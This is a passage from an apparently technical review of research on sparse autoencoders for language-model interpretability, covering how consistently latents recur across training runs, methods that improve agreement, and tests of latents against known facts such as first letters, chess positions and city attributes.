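The simplest method matches each latent in SAE A to the latent in SAE B with the most similar decoder direction, but this allows several latents in A to share a partner. Suppose A has two near-copies of a "question" latent, while B has one "question" latent and one recipe latent. Both of A's latents have a close partner in B, so the match looks complete, although nothing in A corresponds to recipes. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, it has to pair one of A's "question" latents with the recipe latent, and the low similarity of that pair reveals the mismatch. The algorithm needs a lot of time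 and memory for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in a blog post that pairing two dictionaries of 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

Each latent also has two directions, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. In many SAEs these start out equal, but they can diverge during training. Paulo and Belrose computed one pairing of latents from the encoders and another from the decoders. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

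A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is far above chance in 768 dimensions, where the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. But two latents that barely meet this threshold can still differ a good deal, because each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excluded more than 99% of the latents on which the encoder and decoder pairings disagreed.

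The measured overlap between two SAEs can change several-fold with the choice of threshold. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 50 million tokens of Pythia 160M activations with one trained on 500 million. The two SAEs shared 62% of their latents at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7.

### How many latents two runs share

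Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The similarities between paired latents formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs. Allowing several latents to have the same partner left the percentage almost unchanged. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

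EleutherAI's earlier blog post on the same work gives 53% for the comparison on Pythia 160M. Neither text explains the difference, so the 42% figure is best read as approximate.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M. On average, about 35% of the latents in each run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share would have been about 1% if every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, so some latents must recur in almost every run and others in almost none. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly with each additional SAE, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero.

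Pooling runs may not complete the list, since 35% of the latents in a ninth SAE, or about 11,500, are missing from the first eight.

The latents that were active most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to have none. This fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, under which a dictionary recovers the most common atoms first. But many latents without a counterpart were active more often than some latents that had counterparts in all eight.

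Unmatched latents had worse explanations on average than latents that recurred, but many had good ones, so they were not all meaningless. In one run, a latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague explanation about short groups of characters inside longer words. Another latent, for the definite articles and similar words of formal legal language, scored 0.91, and its partner was a latent for punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for the contrast, so they are not typical, but they show that one run can contain an interpretable latent with no single counterpart in another. The second SAE may still carry the same information, spread over several latents.

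Two runs agreed less when the dictionary was larger and when k, the number of active latents, was higher, and they agreed more when training lasted longer. Agreement was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because it tends to worsen with longer training and lower k, both of which made the runs agree more.

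On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This helps to explain why Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents matched between SAEs of the same size. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which were also smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function, which has many local minima. Training reduces the loss step by step from its starting point, so different starting weights can lead to different minima. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and should not be read as a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. They think there are many useful ways to divide the space of activations into categories, and a training run finds one of them.

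### What the unstable latents are

With nine runs, it is hard to distinguish a latent that never recurs from one that recurs occasionally. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64, for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 runs that contained a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7.

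The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, recurred in at least 95% of the runs. About 10%, the unstable latents, recurred in at most 5%. The remaining 38% lay in between.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to the letters "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated explanations for unstable latents and in 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could sort latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

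Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents mattered by setting groups of latents to zero. Because unstable latents activate less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable latent removed in a separate test. Based on average frequencies, the unstable group was about 1.6 times as active in total. Removing it made the reconstruction only slightly worse, whereas removing the stable latents worsened it much more. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers replaced its activations with the altered reconstructions.

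This is reassuring about most of what an SAE captures, but less so for someone looking for one hidden fact. The test removed random groups of latents and averaged the damage over ordinary web text. Removing a latent that mattered a lot on only a few texts would barely change that average.

Individual unstable latents rarely recur across runs, but the region of activation space they occupy does. Measured by effective rank, their decoder directions filled about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for those of the stable latents. The main directions of this region in one run accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable directions in one SAE did about equally well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often divide the same region in different ways.

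An experiment with artificial data tested whether this could happen. The activations were sums of features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered much of the plane's structure.

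The 20 features in the plane were real in the sense that the researchers used them to generate the data. But they broke the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The same activation therefore has several equally short descriptions, as in the time-of-day example. Bhalla and colleagues' account of tiling leads to the same expectation.

The artificial case is much clearer than GPT-2, where the region has an effective dimension of 450 to 500. Two runs could agree on a region that large while disagreeing about almost everything inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove that all unstable latents arise in this way.

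With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The type of SAE had a larger effect, as the table shows for GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs must reconstruct well at several values of k with one dictionary.

| SAE type | Active latents (L0) | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
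|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

SAEs that explain more of the variance are generally less stable, but not always. The JumpReLU SAE explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 48 active latents, but has less than half as many unstable latents.

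### Why 42% and 0.75 are compatible

The average reappearance rate is the share of latents that have a match in another run, averaged over runs. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the same kind of quantity, so the gap between the two figures needs an explanation.

Part of the difference probably comes from the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. How much this matters varies between SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives an extreme case, using SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Comparing decoder directions alone matched 48% of latents to one in another run, while Paulo and Belrose's rule matched 1.7%. One-to-one pairing explains almost none of the difference, since the set of matched latents hardly changed when Gerasimov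 and colleagues switched to it.

The SAEs also differed in size, and the smaller dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues should agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues also used activations from a different language model, and took them from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) rather than from the output of one feedforward layer. Neither the type of SAE nor the amount of training data helps explain the gap, since both groups used TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised agreement. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

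Both studies found that some latents recur in nearly every run and others in almost none, and that rare latents are the least likely to recur.

### Consistency as a goal

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating disagreement between runs as a defect that better methods can fix, rather than something to put up with. If each run gives different latents, researchers have to interpret every new SAE from scratch, and others cannot replicate their findings. Readers also have less reason to trust explanations from an SAE whose training data are private, since they cannot tell a pattern in the data from an accident of one run. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it by altering particular latents rely on those latents being well defined.

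Some researchers reply that an SAE can be useful without being reproducible. Song and colleagues accept this when the SAE is used for exploration, but they want evidence of stability before anyone bases a claim about causes or safety on a latent.

Song and colleagues propose to measure consistency by pairing the latents from two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of their decoder directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80. Because this is an average similarity, it doesn't give the share of latents that recur. The score would be 0.80 if 80% of latents recurred exactly and the rest had partners at right angles to them, or if every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.80. In one comparison between two runs, about 17% of pairs had a similarity below 0.58. The reported scores come from the most consistent training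 setting tried for each type of SAE, so they are attainable rather than typical.

Similarity rose sharply with how often a latent was active. The 33 most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners, while the 127 rarest averaged 0.51. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with the least similar directions averaged 1.7.

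Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, report the reverse. The ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiments had many latents that were hardly ever active, which lowered their average consistency. Rankings of SAE types by consistency therefore depend on the training recipe and on whether the average includes these latents.

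The usual evaluations of SAEs would not reveal how few latents two SAEs share. Ghosh and colleagues examined the same question by varying the amount of training data rather than the seed. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch, and compared those trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on five million tokens preserved 97.9% of the model's predictive performance, measured against deleting the activations altogether, while the reference SAE preserved 98.7%. However, the two SAEs shared only 2.2% of their latents under Paulo and Belrose's rule. At 50 million tokens, predictive performance was nearly identical to the reference SAE's, and the share of latents in common had risen to 29%.

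Results on several other standard tests, such as how well a single latent detects a chosen concept, were about as good with little data as with a lot. An SAE can pass these tests with latents that another SAE doesn't contain. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents converge as data increase, but the proof assumes that a single dictionary minimizes the training loss and that training comes close to it. It is disputed whether these assumptions hold for a language model.

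### Methods that raise agreement

Several groups have redesigned SAEs so that different seeds produce more similar dictionaries. In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which restrict each decoder direction to a weighted average of data points, leaving fewer directions to choose from. They developed the method for models that process images, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions when they applied it to text.

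Nelson and colleagues, whose theorems give conditions for two SAEs to agree, built an "identifiable SAE", or iSAE. They started with AbsTopK, an existing variant of TopK that keeps the k values largest in absolute size. Latents can then be negative, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty on overlap between the decoder directions of latents that compete to describe the same input. A further version replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times.

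The table gives their results for SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with 4,096 latents, 40 of which are active at once. Dictionary similarity is the average similarity between latents matched by Hungarian pairing, as in Song and colleagues' measure. The overlap of active latents is the number active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
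|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE, multistep encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The iSAE is more consistent than the TopK SAE on both measures, but AbsTopK alone is more consistent than either. The multistep encoder has the lowest error and the least agreement, but on artificial data from a known dictionary it was almost perfectly consistent, with a similarity of 0.999 compared with 0.606 for TopK. Those data contained negative values, which a TopK SAE cannot represent, so the comparison favoured the new designs.

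The middle column matters to anyone who wants to know what a model represents on a particular input. An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share only about 23 of their 40 active latents, even though their dictionary similarity is 0.81. Two investigators using these SAEs to read the same activation would start from substantially different descriptions.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that the encoder was the cause. A standard encoder calculates every latent's value in one pass, without accounting for what the other latents already explain, which is why "French law" received a value of 1.28 in the toy dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search, for each input, for the set of values that best balances error against sparsity. This would leave "French law" at or near zero. ConSDL then recalculates the chosen latents' values without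 the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. It also penalizes latents that are active together for pointing in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two language models and two image models, at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL had an average dictionary similarity of 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average of the six. The values of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78 across runs, which was 35.9% higher. The gains over the best existing design on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% for dictionary similarity and 13.3% for correlation. ConSDL also takes more computation, and they tested it only on fairly small models.

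Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler method, penalizing the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, this raised the proportion of latents shared under the strict rule from less than 2% to about 35%. That proportion counts only the latents that remained after training, about 10% of the total. In one configuration, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained.

 

The penalty raised the number of shared latents from at most about 330 to about 600, a smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary, but they did not compare the penalised SAE with an ordinary one of the same reduced size. The surviving latents were more useful for steering. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations shifted the output towards the expected concept in 13% of trials, up from 6%, counting only latents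 with a valid explanation.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs instead of changing the training method. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Selecting latents by how often they recur may well discard rare ones that only a few runs contain.

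### Agreement and truth

If two runs on the same model produce different dictionaries, at most one of them can be the unique list of the model's features, and we can't tell which from the runs themselves. Runs must therefore agree before we can read such a list off a single SAE, but they can find the true features without agreeing fully. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Half of the latents were surplus, and each run used them differently.

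Agreement between runs is also not sufficient evidence that a model uses the features they find. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but this doesn't prove that a model computes with them. An SAE's loss can likewise push every run towards the same mistake, as in Dorrell's result on nested latents. The high stability of ReLU SAEs may partly reflect a bias of this kind.

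Choi and colleagues offer evidence in the other direction. Across their artificial data sets, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were also closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. But they generated those data by choosing features independently, so no feature implied another, and they could not test whether runs would agree on an absorbed latent.

A high similarity score can also come from duplicate latents. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar directions, dictionary similarity on Pythia 160M rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates. Agreement between seeds also does not imply agreement between dictionary sizes. In an image model, a ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six latents for features such as fur, tails and muzzles in a dictionary four times as large.

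Agreement between seeds does give some information about the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few latents were stable across seeds, but many still received explanations with high detection scores. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better than a plausible explanation for screening out latents that reflect nothing the model has learned.

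Comparing runs is a safeguard only if the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably succeeded because of the shared seed. The weekday example shows how this could happen. Seven ways of dividing up the week were equally good, so two independent runs might agree on a "weekend" latent only by luck, while two runs with the same starting weights would tend to end up with the same division.

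Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. If so, SAEs with different starting weights might have shared even less than 2.2% of their latents.

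## Tests on facts whose answers are known in advance

Two SAEs can agree on a latent that misses cases it should cover, so comparing SAEs with each other does not reveal this error. To find it, researchers need to check the latent against facts they already know, such as the first letter of a word or the position of a piece on a chessboard.

Such tests can support weaker or stronger versions of the claim that a model represents some fact p. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. A probe that can read p from the activations supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, that the information is present. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

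Researchers also test whether an SAE latent is active exactly when p is true. Precision is the share of cases where the latent is active in which p is true. Recall is the share of cases where p is true in which the latent is active. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

### The first letter of a word

In 2024, Chanin et al. tested whether latents track the first letter of a word. Their prompts contained a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unfinished line for a new word, such as "dog". They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activation at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.

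They then looked for the same information in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which cover every layer and have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. One latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out for each letter, but no SAE matched the probe's accuracy.

First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Two investigators using SAEs of different sparsity on the same model could therefore make opposite mistakes, one missing words that begin with S and the other including words that don't.

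Chanin et al. traced one such error. In an SAE for layer 3 with an average of 59 active latents, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, which is what a latent would get if it were never active on a wrong word but missed about a third of the right ones. Latent 6510 is not active on the word "short", but latent 1085 is, and it responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

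The model represents the first letter of "short", since the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 carries this information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its value on "short" is about five times that of latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

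To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin et al. set individual latents to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, zeroing it had almost no effect. The model was therefore relying on the part of the "short" latent that encodes the letter S. This is feature absorption, which lowers the training loss because one latent encodes what would otherwise take two.

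Chanin et al. also measured how often this happens. They collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and removing it had a much larger effect than removing any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

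The rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs, and every SAE tested had some absorption, including those trained for the study on two other small models. The rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed letter or the main latent is weakly active. The method stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word has little effect.

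Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and an investigator who finds both can combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the main latent's top texts all fit its label. If a latent has high precision, its activity on a word is good evidence that the model represents the letter, but its inactivity is not evidence that the model doesn't. The evidence that the model represents the first letter of "short" came from a probe and an intervention, and both required the researchers to choose in advance which fact to test.

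### The state of a game board

A model can memorise a word's first letter because it is fixed, but to follow a board game it has to work out the position from a long sequence of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both models receive only a list of moves, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board position from both models' activations.

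Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so the researchers could check 768 statements of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has only black and white discs, so they could check 128.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single latent for each statement, averaged over all statements. Reconstruction measures how accurately the latents can be used together to recover the board. They used 1,000 games to find which statements each latent implied with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they placed a piece on a square whenever any latent that implied it was active, and compared the result with the true board. The table gives the best scores.

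| | SAE | Linear probe | SAE on a model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Splitting can explain why the SAEs score much higher on reconstruction than on coverage. Suppose four latents each activate in a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and in no others. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. Together, they identify the knight every time. The dictionary contains the information that a knight is on f3, but no single latent represents it. An investigator would have to know which latents to combine, and Karvonen and colleagues learned this from the known boards.

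Even with this help, the SAEs did worse than the probes, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not capture everything the models represent about the board. Part of the gap might come from the simple rule they used to combine latents, and they note that a different rule could give quite different results.

A latent can also score low because the researchers' statements divide up the facts differently from the way the model represents them. The chess latents usually tracked facts relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using only activations from just before White's move. If they had included Black's moves, a perfect latent for "my king is pinned" would have looked unreliable when scored against "the white king is pinned".

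### Changing a city's country but not its continent

A latent can be active at the right times without influencing what the model does. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests influence directly. A method has to find the part of an activation that carries one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, and change that attribute without changing the others.

The test uses an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on "Paris" and on "Tokyo", then replace selected parts of the activation for Paris with the corresponding parts for Tokyo. If those parts encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

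Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four public SAEs on 1,600 ordered pairs drawn from 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 Small correctly predicted. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select which latents to swap. They also trained a mask over the individual entries of the activation, which they call neurons. As an upper reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions for one chosen attribute from labelled examples.

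The table gives the results for changing the country at layer 1, as percentages. Apollo trained two of the SAEs partly to preserve the model's outputs.

| | Country changed correctly | Continent preserved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Apollo SAE (outputs and later layers) | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Apollo SAE (outputs only) | 84 | 24 | 54 |
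| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |

A method may average in the low seventies without separating country from continent. Swapping the whole activation would always give the new country, and would give the right continent whenever the two cities shared one. If 46% of the pairs did, this swap would score 73, the average of 100 and 46. The mask for neurons selected 89% of them, which is close to swapping the whole activation.

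The DAS result shows that GPT-2 Small has directions that carry country and continent separately, although the test pairs came from the same 40 cities as the training pairs. The SAEs did not isolate those directions. The Bloom SAE failed partly because it lost information. The model could name only 56% of the countries when it used that SAE's reconstruction with nothing swapped. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95% of that knowledge, so its failure is stronger evidence that its latents mix the two facts. One possible cause is that some latents stand for whole cities, so that swapping them would change every fact about the city. An investigator could then correctly label a latent "Paris" without finding any latent for "Paris is in France".

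In later work on larger models, SAEs still score below the reference. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of tests for SAEs, extended the city test to languages and added Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. It gives 0.87 as the upper reference score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, which scored 0.71. Reducing absorption doesn't seem to raise the score much either. Jin and colleagues' C2R penalty reduced both absorption and splitting but left the score about the same.

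*MIB* (2025) applied interchange interventions to two things a model works out while answering a question. The first was the position of the correct answer in a list of four options. At the best layer of Gemma 2, interventions produced the expected output in 88% of cases with DAS, 80% with neurons (raw entries of the activation) chosen by a mask, and 70% with SAE latents. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 84%, 82% and 67%. The second was whether an addition requires carrying a one. Here SAE latents did about as well as neurons, scoring 44% against 43% for Gemma 2 and 55% against 58% for Llama 3.1. Overall, SAE latents were no better than neurons for locating what a model has computed.

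### Sparse probing

Even if latents do not isolate facts cleanly, they might still make them easier to detect. If a few latents match the relevant concept, a probe that uses only those latents should need fewer training examples than one that uses the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a headline appeared on a front page.

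They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of each text. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on those latents. They compared these SAE probes with probes trained directly on the activations using five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

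With 113 tasks and many SAEs, some SAE probe is bound to do best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and tested it on new data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data.

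SAE probes also did not improve average performance when there were few training examples, sometimes only two, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In both settings, this procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 of the tasks, but they did no better on new data. An SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

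The latents' labels did help explain some failures. The eight latents selected to detect the phrase "living room" included one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved performance on the altered texts.

These results concern facts that the researchers had already named. For such facts, an ordinary probe can show that the information is present, and an SAE adds little evidence. The results do not test whether SAEs can help people discover concepts nobody thought to look for, which Peng and colleagues consider their most valuable use. But someone reading through an SAE's latents can only discover a fact that way if individual latents track facts well. On the same 113 tasks, Chanin tested a Gemma Scope SAE for the smaller Gemma 2 2B and measured an average accuracy of 76% with the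 best single latent and 80% with five latents together.

### Whether latents describe the model or the text

A latent labelled "legal text" may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Activations carry information about the input even in a model with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with an untrained GPT-2.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several versions of those models with random weights. They then had a language model write and test explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively poorly.

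The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that random models score well because they still turn repeated occurrences of a token such as "dog" into similar activations, from which an SAE can learn an easily explained "dog" latent. Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if the trained models had learned more abstract concepts.

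The board-game SAEs easily passed a similar control, in which random weights reduced the reconstruction score for chess from 0.85 to 0.01. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare patterns often coincide with meaningful concepts in language but need not in board games. A network also has to compute where every piece stands, because the positions are not written out in the list of moves. Facts that a model has to compute are better tests of what it represents than facts visible in the wording of the input.

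Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the city test.

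These SAEs were less random than the restriction suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. That is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAEs could still learn a lot.

A version with completely fixed random directions is a cleaner control. On the city test, it scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained SAEs. Changing nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve the other attributes but fail to change the target. Training the directions therefore helps to separate facts, but in one comparison it made no difference to sparse probing, where both versions scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so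 a good probing score is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a unit in the model.

A latent can also reflect something the model has learned but have a misleading label. Several research groups have identified "reasoning features" by choosing the latents whose activations differ most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. But reasoning text also contains characteristic words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that detected only those words would also be chosen.

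In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that merely contains words typical of reasoning, and stay active when someone rephrases the reasoning without changing its logic. They examined the 100 most promising latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

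Researchers found the words that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination tested. For the rest, they had a language model look for counterexamples. It wrote text that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No latent met all three conditions.

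The insertion test is fairly easy to pass. Ma and colleagues counted a rise of 0.8 standard deviations as a large effect, and used whichever way of inserting the words had the strongest effect. A latent could pass and still be much more active on real reasoning. The counterexamples are harder to dismiss, because they separate the latent's activity from the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SAEs might favor such cues. Suppose reasoning adds two components to an activation. One is a cue of strength 1 in a single direction. The other has the same typical strength overall but is spread randomly over 100 directions, so each has a strength of about 0.1. With a dictionary of perpendicular directions and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the best latent values are 0.2 below the true strengths, and anything weaker than 0.2 becomes zero. The cue's latent therefore has a value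 of 0.8, while about 95% of the other latents are zero. This calculation assumes a fixed dictionary, and a real SAE might learn latents for common combinations of those directions. But it shows how a model could represent that it is checking an earlier step, for example, while the SAE retains little more than the word "wait".

Researchers can also test what a latent does inside the model rather than which texts activate it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used model weights to find latents that should promote a group of closely related words, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice". About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models met their criteria. They then removed such latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models processed text. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the model's score for the expected word more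 than removing a comparable latent did. These latents therefore affect the model's output, but promoting words about cold is not the same as representing that something is frozen.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

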